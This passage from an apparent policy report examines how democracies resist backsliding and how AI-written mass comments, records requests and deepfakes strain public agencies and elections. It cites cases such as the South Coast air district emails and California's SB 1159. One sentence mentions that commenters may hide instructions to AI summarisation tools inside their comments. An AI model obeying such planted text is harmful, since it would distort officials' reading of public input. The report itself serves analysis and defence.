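The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on December 7 because most of his party walked out. A second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than necessary. In early January the president's guards turned away investigators who came to arrest him, but the investigators succeeded on their second try. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office, and in June voters elected the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

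Both the Assembly and the court had recent experience of removing a president, Park Geun-hye, in 2016 and 2017. Yet Boese and colleagues found no clear link between legislatures and resilience. One likely reason is that V-Dem's measure covers routine oversight, so a single emergency vote hardly affects it. Another is that in many backsliding countries the leader's own party controls the legislature, and even a well-run legislature may then do little to stop the leader. In South Korea, the opposition had a majority.

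In Brazil, the threat came from President Jair Bolsonaro, who lost the election of October 30, 2022, to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. The electoral court announced the result that evening, and its president, Alexandre de Moraes, later rejected a request from Bolsonaro's party to discard the votes from older voting machines. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that Bolsonaro had discussed with them a decree to overturn the result, and that they had refused to take part.

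On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Lula placed the capital's security forces under federal control, and police cleared the buildings the same day. In June 2023 the electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison for attempting a coup.

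Judges did more in Brazil than in any of the other three cases, and their role there is the most disputed. Prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill Moraes, who led the investigation and sat on the panel that convicted Bolsonaro. Critics object that he was judging his own case. A court that stops a coup can still lose the trust of the losing side, and it will need that trust next time. Bianchi and colleagues note that many Brazilians still believe the 2022 election was rigged, and that prosecuting senior officers has strained relations with the armed forces. Brazil's score has risen by 0.16 since 2022. The October 2026 general election will be the first presidential vote since the attack and will test whether the losers now accept the count.

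### Poland and Hungary

In Poland and Hungary, the governments that weakened democracy had years to change the law and fill offices with allies. An election could remove the government but leave those laws and officials in place.

The Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power in Poland in 2015. It refused to recognize judges the outgoing parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and appointed its own instead. A January 2016 law let a minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio, and dozens of journalists lost their jobs or resigned under pressure. PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December.

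Within days, Tusk's culture minister dismissed the heads of the public broadcasters. He used company law to bypass a media council that PiS had created, and lawyers who had opposed PiS disagreed about whether this was legal. When the government took the slower route of passing laws, it ran into opponents in office. The Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the media changes. Parliament then passed two bills to reform the Tribunal, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, blocked them. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the lower house, which Tusk's coalition does not have. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the election to succeed Duda, so the presidency remained an obstacle.

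Bianchi and colleagues see a general dilemma here. A new government that follows every rule may achieve little before the next election. It can act faster by breaking rules to remove its predecessor's appointees, but this weakens respect for the law and gives the next government an excuse to do the same. Poland's score has nonetheless risen by 0.23 since 2022, the second-largest gain among the ten current U-turns, so voters can evidently restore much of a democracy even while the courts remain in dispute.

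Hungary had fallen much further. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution without the opposition. Fidesz removed checks on the government, restricted the press and redrew the electoral system. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, so in Boese and colleagues' terms it had failed at both stages. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 0.45, the largest of the current declines that did not follow a recent period of democratization.

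Fidesz still lost the April 2026 election. The Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded on election night. The electoral system that Fidesz had designed gives extra seats to the largest party, which this time was Tisza. Hungary's elections had been unfair, but opponents could still run, votes still counted and the loser accepted the result.

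The new government inherited a president and a Constitutional Court elected by Fidesz-controlled parliaments. Unlike Tusk, Magyar has the votes to change the constitution and replace such officials lawfully. He can therefore avoid Poland's deadlock, but Orbán used the same power from 2010, and no domestic institution can easily stop a government that has it. V-Dem's first scores for the election year are due in 2027, and nobody can apply Bianchi and colleagues' five-year test to Hungary before 2031.

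### From cases to causes

Some political scientists think headlines overstate the danger. Daniel Treisman noted in 2023 that the share of liberal democracies had fallen from 24 to 19 percent since 2010, while the share of democracies of all kinds remained close to its historical high. Kurt Weyland studied about forty populist governments in Europe and Latin America and found that only a small minority destroyed democracy. He argues that populists need both weak institutions and an unusual opportunity to do so, such as a severe crisis that the leader manages to solve or a windfall from oil and gas. Most populists lack at least one of these, and many govern badly enough to lose office. Nord and Lindberg likewise observe that would-be autocrats who fail have typically made serious mistakes, such as mismanaging the economy.

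Weyland's finding that democracy usually survives the election of a populist is a useful correction, but counting collapses leaves out less severe damage. For example, Poland never became an autocracy, but its government was still fighting over the Constitutional Tribunal years after PiS lost power.

It is harder to say what caused the recoveries. There are only four cases, and they are well known because the leader failed. To learn whether mass protest works, for example, we also have to look at Serbia, where huge demonstrations began in 2024 and continued throughout 2025, but which V-Dem still classes as an autocracy whose elections are neither free nor fair. El Salvador had a constitutional court too, until a Congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele replaced its judges, who had stood in the way of his re-election.

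Wealth may also explain part of the link between strong courts and democratic survival, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Richer countries tend to have better-paid judges, more educated voters and more independent newspapers, so some of the apparent effect of strong courts may come from prosperity. When Boese and colleagues included income per person in their model, strong courts were still linked to survival and income was not, although income is a crude measure of these advantages. Hungary also shows that belonging to the European Union, a group of rich democracies, does not guarantee that a democracy will survive.

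*Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) offers a more demanding test. It takes 50 cases since 1990 in which an elected government began to dismantle democracy, and pairs as many as possible with a country in the same region that had similar institutions but did not decline. To test whether legislative investigations protect democracy, for example, it compares Hungary in 2004 and 2005 with Albania in 2013 and 2014. The two were roughly similar on other measures of legislative oversight but differed in how often they held investigations. The paper repeats this for 21 features, including courts, legislatures, civil society and public support for democracy.

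Van Lit found that no single formal institution made a clear difference to whether backsliding began. Only polarization over political issues had a consistent effect, and less polarized countries were less likely to decline.

Van Lit's result weakens the argument for putting courts first but does not refute it. The samples were small (28 to 48 pairs), and many of the matches were poor. Van Lit warns that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. He also studied only how backsliding begins, whereas some of the best evidence for courts concerns what happens afterwards.

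The polarization result also warrants caution, because testing 21 features at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one significant result by chance. Taken literally, van Lit's smallest estimate would mean that moving from the most to the least polarized society cuts the odds of backsliding by a factor of more than 20 million, which suggests that the data are too limited to measure the size of the effect. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, find in V-Dem data for 1900 to 2024 that polarization rises before democracies collapse. But leaders who want more power often deliberately increase polarization, so it may be partly a cause of backsliding and partly a tool for it.

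### What to maintain first

The best-supported way to stop democratic decline is to keep elections capable of removing a government. Voters removed governments in Brazil, Poland, Hungary and Zambia, and Nord and Lindberg report that democracies that halt a decline before breakdown usually do so through elections. An election only has to be fair enough for the opposition to run and win. Honest vote counting and prompt announcement of the result therefore deserve attention before almost anything else.

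Courts come second. They are the only current institution that Boese and colleagues link to resilience at both stages, and they were essential in South Korea and Brazil. Van Lit's results suggest that courts cannot protect democracy alone, and the Polish case shows that a captured court obstructs repair. The rules for choosing judges matter as much as the judges' powers. Germany acted on this in 2024 by writing the basic structure of its Federal Constitutional Court, including its sixteen judges and their twelve-year terms, into the constitution, which takes a two-thirds majority to change. Such a rule would have stopped PiS, but Orbán had the two-thirds majority needed to change it.

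Legislators' ability to meet and vote in an emergency is also worth protecting, as is the independence of senior officials and military officers. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from individual cases, because statistical studies cannot easily measure how a general will respond to an illegal order. But the precautions take little effort. A parliament can decide in advance where it would meet if soldiers closed its building, and officers can learn which orders they must refuse.

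A free press and independent associations are harder to rank. Backsliding governments evidently regard both as obstacles. Media censorship is their most common tactic, followed by repression of civil society, which Nord and colleagues find has worsened in 30 countries. An earlier study by Melis Laebens and Anna Lührmann, which van Lit discusses, found that resistance from civil society was pivotal in Benin, Ecuador and South Korea. But van Lit found no separate protective effect from either in his comparisons, perhaps because journalists and civic groups need voters and courts to act on what they reveal. Polarization might matter more than any of these, but van Lit proposes only that politicians could reduce it by changing their own conduct, and he does not test how to get them to change.

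About four in five democracies that began a serious decline broke down, and most that recovered did not keep their gains for five years. Acting on all of these priorities before a decline begins therefore looks like a better use of effort than trying to reverse one, even allowing for the fact that countries that begin to decline were often weaker to start with.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from before AI was in wide use. Boese and colleagues' data end in 2019, and the data in Nord and colleagues' 2024 paper end in 2022, when language models first reached a mass audience. There are too few recent cases to show whether the same institutions protect a democracy in which AI writes much of the political argument and handles much of the administration.

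Several of the successes also depended on people who were physically present and could refuse. In South Korea, legislators had to reach the chamber, and a commander had to decide whether to clear it. In Brazil, two service chiefs declined to back a decree that was of little use without troops. Poland and Hungary relied on this less because millions of voters decided the outcome, though officials still had to count the votes and hand over their offices. If machines could do the work of the soldiers and officials, a president would need to persuade fewer people. None of the statistical studies measures how much the need for cooperation contributed, because every government in their data needed it.

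## Keeping public comment and records requests usable

Between elections, citizens reach officials mostly through administrative procedures such as public comment, objections to building plans and requests for government records. Almost anyone can use these procedures, usually for free, so the effort of writing was the main limit on how many submissions officials received.

In the nitrate rule example, the waterworks manager had to find the proposal, work out what it would cost her and spend an evening on a letter. Most people with only a mild opinion would not have bothered. This effort kept the number of letters low enough for a small staff to read and made each letter a rough sign of concern. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, makes the same point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. He asks how a mayor or senator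 can know what matters to the public if AI reduces that effort to zero.

Officials cannot legally ignore public comments and records requests. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, lists some of their duties. A state agency must let any interested person comment on a proposed regulation. An agency that prepares an environmental review must consider every comment that arrives on time. An agency that receives a records request has ten days to decide whether it must release the records and to explain its decision. These duties apply however long the sender spent writing, so a request that takes a few seconds to generate can require a clerk to search several years of email.

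AI-written objections can cause trouble even when nobody commits fraud. In the United Kingdom, a service called Objector scans a planning application for possible objections, ranks them by likely impact, and writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. Its founders built it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. If a thousand people use such a service against one project, the planning office gets a thousand competent letters from real people with sincere objections. It has to deal with all of them, and it can no longer tell the few people who are desperate from the many who spent two minutes on a letter.

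### From copied letters to machine-written ones

People flooded public comment procedures before language models could write convincing letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

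Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The marketing firms it used were supposed to recruit real supporters, but most of them copied names and addresses from lists and falsely claimed that those people had consented. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under made-up names. The fakes probably did not decide the outcome, because the FCC's majority had proposed the repeal before most of them arrived, but they made the totals useless as a guide to public opinion.

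Many of the 2017 comments repeated the same sentences or recombined a fixed set of phrases, which helped analysts find them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed that language models could produce comments without this repetition. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the government was taking comments on the request. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model, on earlier comments about similar requests and used a program to submit 1,001 of the comments it wrote over four days. The website accepted them all, and they made up more than half of the 1,810 it received. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them. When he asked people to tell human comments from machine-written ones, they did no better than guessing.

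Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether politicians' offices would notice AI-written mail. In 2020 they sent more than 32,000 emails on six issues to over 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the others by GPT-3. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, they answered the AI-written emails less often, by about four percentage points on average. Across all six issues the gap was just under two points. A reply suggests that the staff took the sender for a constituent, but it does not prove that the email influenced anyone, since an office may answer all its mail politely. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, so officials today would probably find the difference even harder to spot.

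### The South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. According to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), the rules set targets for the zero-emission share of manufacturers' sales, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers that sold too many gas appliances would pay a surcharge. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

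According to South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*, the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules on June 6, 2025. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, though its agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments.

The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters" quickly. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database. When the district amended the rules halfway through, CiviClick ran a second round, which Klink said produced three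 times as many emails as the first. Klink has not said who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but this does not show that the gas company funded the emails.

The district's staff became suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several emails appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Two confirmed that they had sent their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. The district called the result inconclusive.

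Three people disowned messages sent in their names, and the irregular emails suggest that the problem went further. It is much less certain that AI wrote the messages. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, which broke the story in February 2026, attributed the emails to an AI-powered platform. After publication, Clevinger told the newspaper that CiviClick had not used AI to write letters in this campaign, though it does in others. He cited confidentiality agreements in declining to explain how the company had produced the emails, and suggested that the three people might have forgotten sending them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial and wants a formal investigation. The interview mentions "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters, which is consistent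 with AI, but ordinary software can also fill a template with personal details.

The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". But Klink and Clevinger were promoting their services, and the board faced other pressure. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, and two days before the vote Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, asked the district to reject them, as San Diego Voice & Viewpoint reported. V. Manuel Perez, one of the seven members who voted no, cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses in his office's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). This was also the campaign's main argument, so his explanation doesn't show whether the emails mattered. The rules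 would have passed if two of the seven had voted the other way, and nobody outside the board can know whether two would have done so without the emails.

Later accounts often left out these doubts. An association of California counties and its allies told legislators that "many" people had disowned their emails in the district's check, when three had. Mary Nichols, a former head of the state's air regulator, wrote in the Los Angeles Times of a "flood of fake comments", though nobody has established how many were fake.

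A similar case followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a local business association organised the Common Sense Coalition. The coalition used a platform called Speak4 to email the regional air district's board about pollution rules. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle that at least ten of the emails used people's names without their consent. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the business group denied using AI in this campaign. Here too, the evidence that names were misused is much stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the emails.

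### What a check of senders can establish

Asking people whether they sent a comment is the most direct way to test for false names, but the result can easily mislead when few people answer. In an invented example, an agency contacts 200 of its 20,000 commenters, chosen at random. Sixty reply; 36 confirm their comments and 24 say they didn't send them.

Of the 60 people who replied, 24 (40 percent) disowned their comments. The share of all the comments that are forged may be higher or lower, because the 140 people who did not reply may be different. Someone who never wrote a comment may be more likely to reply, out of anger, or may ignore the message as spam. The forged share of the 200 could be anywhere from 12 percent (24 comments), if everyone who did not reply wrote theirs, to 82 percent (164 comments), if none of them did.

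The gap between the two figures is 70 percentage points, the share of people who did not reply. A larger sample with the same response rate would leave the gap as wide, so the agency would do better to follow up with the people who did not reply. If it telephones all 140 and reaches 100, of whom 30 disown their comments and 70 confirm them, the possible range shrinks to between 27 and 47 percent. The same calculation shows why the district could not draw a conclusion from the South Coast check.

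| | Contacted | Confirmed | Disowned | No answer | Possible forged share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 200 | 36 | 24 | 140 | 12% to 82% |
| After telephone calls | 200 | 106 | 54 | 40 | 27% to 47% |
| South Coast | 172 | 2 | 3 | 167 | 2% to 99% |

Even before the telephone calls, the agency in the example knows that at least 12 percent of the people in its random sample disowned their comments. Allowing for sampling error, at least about 8 percent of all 20,000 comments, or some 1,600, are probably forged. That is enough to justify an investigation and to stop treating the total as a measure of opinion. The agency can also mark the 24 disowned comments in its records, but it cannot throw out the other 19,976, since most of them may be genuine.

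These ranges assume that people remember correctly and tell the truth. A person may have clicked on a petition without realising that it would send an email, and Clevinger's suggestion that people forget becomes more plausible with every month. An agency should therefore contact its sample within days of receiving the comments, and it can do so before the decision, when a finding could still affect the vote.

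### What the other defences cost

Checking who people are before they comment would prevent more forgery than checking a sample afterwards. The simplest check is to ask for a postcode or the person's connection to the issue, as two planning specialists suggest in Planning Magazine. This takes honest commenters almost no effort, but a company with a marketing database already has people's postcodes. A stronger check is to email each commenter a confirmation link, which would stop most uses of a stranger's real email address but not a sender who opens new accounts in bulk. The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments.

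Requiring official identification would stop nearly all impersonation, but would also discourage comments from people who have no documents or who fear their employer or landlord. Oakland Privacy, a California civil liberties group, points out that people at local government meetings in the state need not give their real names. One compromise is to verify people privately and publish their comments without names, but the agency would then hold a list linking names to opinions, which could leak.

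Limits on how much one person can send depend on such checks, because otherwise a sender can evade the limit by changing names. These limits make most sense for records requests, because each one creates new work. The vice mayor of Vacaville, a city near Sacramento, said AI-generated requests were slowing the city's answers to residents, the Los Angeles Times reported. A city could answer one request from each person before starting on anyone's second. Someone who files 500 would wait a long time, while a resident with a single question would hardly notice. But journalists and researchers, who sometimes have good reason to file many requests, would wait too. California agencies can already ask people to narrow requests that are too broad. Opponents of new restrictions consider that power sufficient, though it helps less with large numbers of small requests.

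AI can also help staff read public comments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute that has worked with California on consultations, describes officials using AI to summarise public input and link each summary to particular people's comments. The links let a legislator, a judge or the commenter check whether the summary is fair. A model that looks for common themes can still miss a point that only one person makes, such as a correction to the agency's figures. An agency can measure how often this happens with planted letters, as in the simulation proposed earlier for the nitrate rule. If the software misses too many, staff should at least read a random sample of what it sets aside. Some senders may also hide instructions to the AI in their comments.

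A cheaper defence against mass comment campaigns is to ignore how many people make each point. American federal agencies can do this because rulemaking is not a vote. They have to answer each significant point however many people make it, so twenty thousand emails making the same three points would need only three answers. This would remove much of the reward for astroturfing, which means organising a campaign to look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. Nichols recalls that her agency often heard from people worried about the burden of a rule and worked to make its rules cheaper to follow, which an agency can do in response to a single well-informed letter.

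But discounting volume has a drawback when the decision-makers are politicians, as many of the South Coast board's members are. They have good reason to want to know how many people object to a surcharge on water heaters, and people without lawyers or lobbyists may have little to offer except their numbers. A survey of randomly chosen residents would measure opinion much better than counting comments does, and a citizens' panel chosen by lot could also discuss the proposal. Both cost money, and neither would be likely to include the one waterworks manager who knows the price of the filter, so an agency that needs both her facts and a reliable measure of opinion has to collect them separately.

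### California's law

Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 on February 18, 2026, a day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. The legislature passed it in August, with no votes against it in either house's final vote, and the governor signed it on September 30. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), an article by the law firm Sheppard.

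The law bans knowingly using AI to make it look as if a real person contacted a government agency. It also declares that AI systems and robots are not "persons" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review, so agencies don't have to respond to them. Cabaldon said that AI "is not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting", or to an answer to a records request within ten days. A related law, AB 1821, changes that deadline to ten business days for everyone, which gives clerks a little more time without reducing their workload.

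The law still protects people who use AI to help them take part, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The legislature added this protection after civil liberties groups objected to the bill. It did not define ordinary participation, so a reporter who uses AI to send the same request to 400 cities cannot be sure of being covered.

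The committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill's effect was uncertain, since no agency had been treating AI systems as people. The harder problem is telling which submissions come from machines. The law allows agencies to use detection tools that developers must provide under another California law, the AI Transparency Act. But the committee describes these as tools for detecting AI-made audio, images and video. They might expose a fake speaker at an online hearing, but they would not help an agency check 20,000 emails for machine-written text.

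The new prohibition also might not have applied to the South Coast campaign. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick did not use AI to write the letters, the law might not cover even forged messages, and prosecutors would have to rely on older laws against fraud or identity theft. If AI did write the letters and the senders approved them, the law would probably allow them. The only case it clearly covers is the use of AI together with false names. CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already complies.

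The First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom, worries that an agency could decide an inconvenient request came from a machine and ignore it. The new law gives officials no criteria for identifying machine requests and creates no new way for a person mistaken for a machine to object. This risk is greatest where officials already want to avoid scrutiny, which is also where public records matter most. It would be safer for agencies to ask the sender of a suspected machine request to confirm that a person is behind it, and to set the request aside only if nobody answers.

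### People who could not have written before

Many of these defences would also burden people whom AI has helped to take part for the first time. According to the committee's analysis, AI can be especially valuable to people with disabilities, although the analysis cites no study of how many have benefited. A night-shift worker may have a strong opinion about a bus route but no time to write about it, and someone who learned English recently may fear that officials will dismiss a clumsy letter. Effort was never a fair test of concern, because it is much harder for a single parent with two jobs to spend an evening writing than for a retired lawyer, and a company can pay someone to write.

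This is a good argument against penalising comments merely because AI helped write them. Software that claims to detect machine-written text would also make mistakes, and it could wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, but classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. Detectors may have improved since, but an agency that used them would still be judging people by their writing style.

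The argument is much weaker against checks on identity and quantity. A person who uses AI to write one letter under her own name can confirm by email that she sent it. She also benefits from such checks, because her letter will count for less if officials believe most letters are fake. Plummer fears that agencies will end up in "a race to the bottom", in which fake comments make all comments less credible and the defences discourage people from writing. To avoid this, agencies should make the check as light as they can and tell people in advance how it works.

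Better access does not solve the problem of volume. With AI, a shift worker can write a persuasive letter in five minutes, but a campaign with half a million addresses can help produce thousands in that time, and a tired official may read none of them. Agencies could make individual letters more useful by asking for facts that a campaign wouldn't know. For a rule on nitrate in drinking water, the form might ask each water supplier how many homes it serves and what price it was quoted for a filter. It might also let people answer by voice or in their own language. AI could help them phrase their answers, and an engineer could check the price with the firm that quoted it.

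## Keeping elections fair and their results believed

An election can remove a government only if it meets three conditions. The voter rolls and the count have to be accurate. Voters have to know when, where and how to vote, and must not rely on forged evidence about the candidates. The losers also have to accept the result. Viktor Orbán accepted his defeat in April 2026, but many of Jair Bolsonaro's supporters had not accepted his in January 2023.

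Election officials can use AI to invent voters, or can remove real voters by mistake when they use software to clean up the rolls. Campaigns can use AI to fabricate statements by their opponents. A candidate who wants to reject a result can dismiss real evidence as fake, which sounds more plausible now that people know how convincing fakes have become.

### Voter rolls

Nigeria's electoral commission is preparing for a general election in 2027. Its preliminary voter register contained suspicious photographs in records from Etsako West, a district of Edo State, and some appeared to be AI-generated. According to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, the commission's technology director linked some of the AI images to irregularities by registration officers who had access to the system.

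If he is right, insiders were responsible. The photograph is supposed to show that a real person came to register, but an officer who can generate a face can make an entry without anyone coming. Officers could always have copied a photograph from another record, but software that searches for duplicates can catch a copied face. It can't catch a generated face that matches no other record. The commission could still catch such entries by logging which officer made each one and sending someone to visit a random sample of the people listed. Because these photographs were found in a preliminary register, there was still time to correct it.

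In the United States, the main dispute is about removing people from the voter rolls. The Trump administration expanded SAVE, a federal tool for checking citizenship and immigration status. A federal judge found the new version unlawful in June 2026, after officials had run tens of millions of voters' data through it (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*). The tool compares government records and is not known to use AI, but AI-based checks would face the same problem with rare cases.

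Suppose a tool that checks voter rolls for non-citizens correctly clears 99.9 percent of citizens. If it checks 40 million citizens, it will wrongly flag 40,000 of them. If the rolls also include 4,000 non-citizens and the tool flags them all, about 91 percent of the people it flags will still be entitled to vote. Election offices can use such a list to decide whom to write to, but they should not remove anyone without notice and enough time to reply.

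### Fakes before polling day

The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire went out on January 21, 2024, two days before the primary. The League of Women Voters, which sued over the calls, said they also displayed a false caller number linked to a prominent person in state politics. Biden still won easily through write-in votes, since his name was not on the ballot.

Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, admitted organising them, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not recognised it. The Federal Communications Commission, however, fined Kramer $6 million, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden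 robocalls found not guilty* (2025) notes, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. Both cases rested on existing rules about caller ID, so the commission did not need a new law on AI. In February 2024, after the calls, it also confirmed that existing law bans cloned voices in robocalls, according to Fortune (2024).

Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and some commentators concluded that the recording was the cause. But nobody has measured how many voters heard it, or how many of them changed their minds.

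Before Hungary's 2026 election, Orbán's official Facebook account published a video in which his opponent, Péter Magyar, appeared to take a call from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The call was invented, but Jakobson acknowledges in *Will AI turn voters into livestock?* that the video carried a notice that AI had made it. Orbán lost heavily, though this does not show that the video had no effect.

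The public evidence on Romania's 2024 presidential election is mostly about methods other than AI, though people often say AI overturned it. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, came first in the opening round in November. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result, but annulled the vote days later, after the president had published intelligence files on the campaign. The files described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, undeclared payments to influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. The court's decision also mentioned the non-transparent use of artificial intelligence, but the files contained little about AI, and nobody identified a fake recording that played a part comparable to the Biden calls.

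The recount had found no reason to doubt the count, so the court argued that voters had been misled and that the candidates had not competed on equal terms. This made the ruling harder for Georgescu's supporters to accept, particularly as much of the evidence came from intelligence agencies. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

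### AI in the 2026 American midterms

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the press reported 220 AI-made political ads and more than $137 million in spending on them. The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, and include ads that AI only partly generated or enhanced. According to the group's September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), staff find the ads by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports about AI-made ads, and checking ads that look suspicious. The group considers its totals an undercount because AI use may leave no visible trace and federal law does not require a label.

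| Count | AI-made ads | Spending on them | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| To October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |
| After the vote | not reported | at least $187 million | not reported |

The May share of labelled ads comes from the group's release *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October figures come from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Because the researchers search for labels, they are more likely to find labelled ads, so the true share of AI-made ads with a label is probably lower than 27 percent.

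Spending on such ads had grown from less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, by the same group's count, but it remained a small part of all political ad spending. That total had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the group's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so even the post-election figure of $187 million for AI-made ads is less than 3 percent of it.

Some of the ads were obvious jokes. One from Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, showed his opponent Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse. Other ads were realistic. PolitiFact examined ads by the group Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, made remarks at events that never took place.

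More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), published three weeks after the vote, found strategists from both parties who thought the ads had made little difference. This is informed opinion, since nobody compared similar voters who had and had not seen the ads. The losses are weak evidence too, because candidates backed by AI-made ads could both win and lose. Ken Paxton's side used them in both of his Texas contests, and he won the Republican primary and then lost to Talarico.

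Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, blames an AI-made ad for his primary loss. The ad showed him holding hands with two left-wing congresswomen and checking into a hotel with them. *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that the ad carried a label calling it satire and disclosing the use of AI. Massie said the ad had worked on older voters. A defeated politician has a reason to blame a fake, but he could be right that a label does not cancel the impression a realistic scene leaves.

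### Has synthetic media changed a result?

Research on earlier elections mostly supports the strategists. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found AI-enabled interference in 19 national elections between January 2023 and May 2024, but no clear sign that it had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They argued that people could have made similar content to that in the deceptive cases cheaply without AI, for example with an actor or ordinary editing software.

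An experiment by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger suggests why fake videos have not been more influential. They presented Americans with an invented scandal about a politician as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written report. The video was no more convincing than the other two. People judge a story partly by what they already think of the politician, and video does not change that very much.

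This is good evidence against the claim that deepfakes have been deciding national elections. It is weaker evidence about the future, because most of the fakes were cruder than those campaigns can now make. It is also of little use for judging contests with few reporters or opinion polls, where a fake recording that shifted 300 votes could decide a county election without anyone noticing. It also doesn't cover chatbots that argue with individual voters, which have produced larger effects in experiments than ads usually do.

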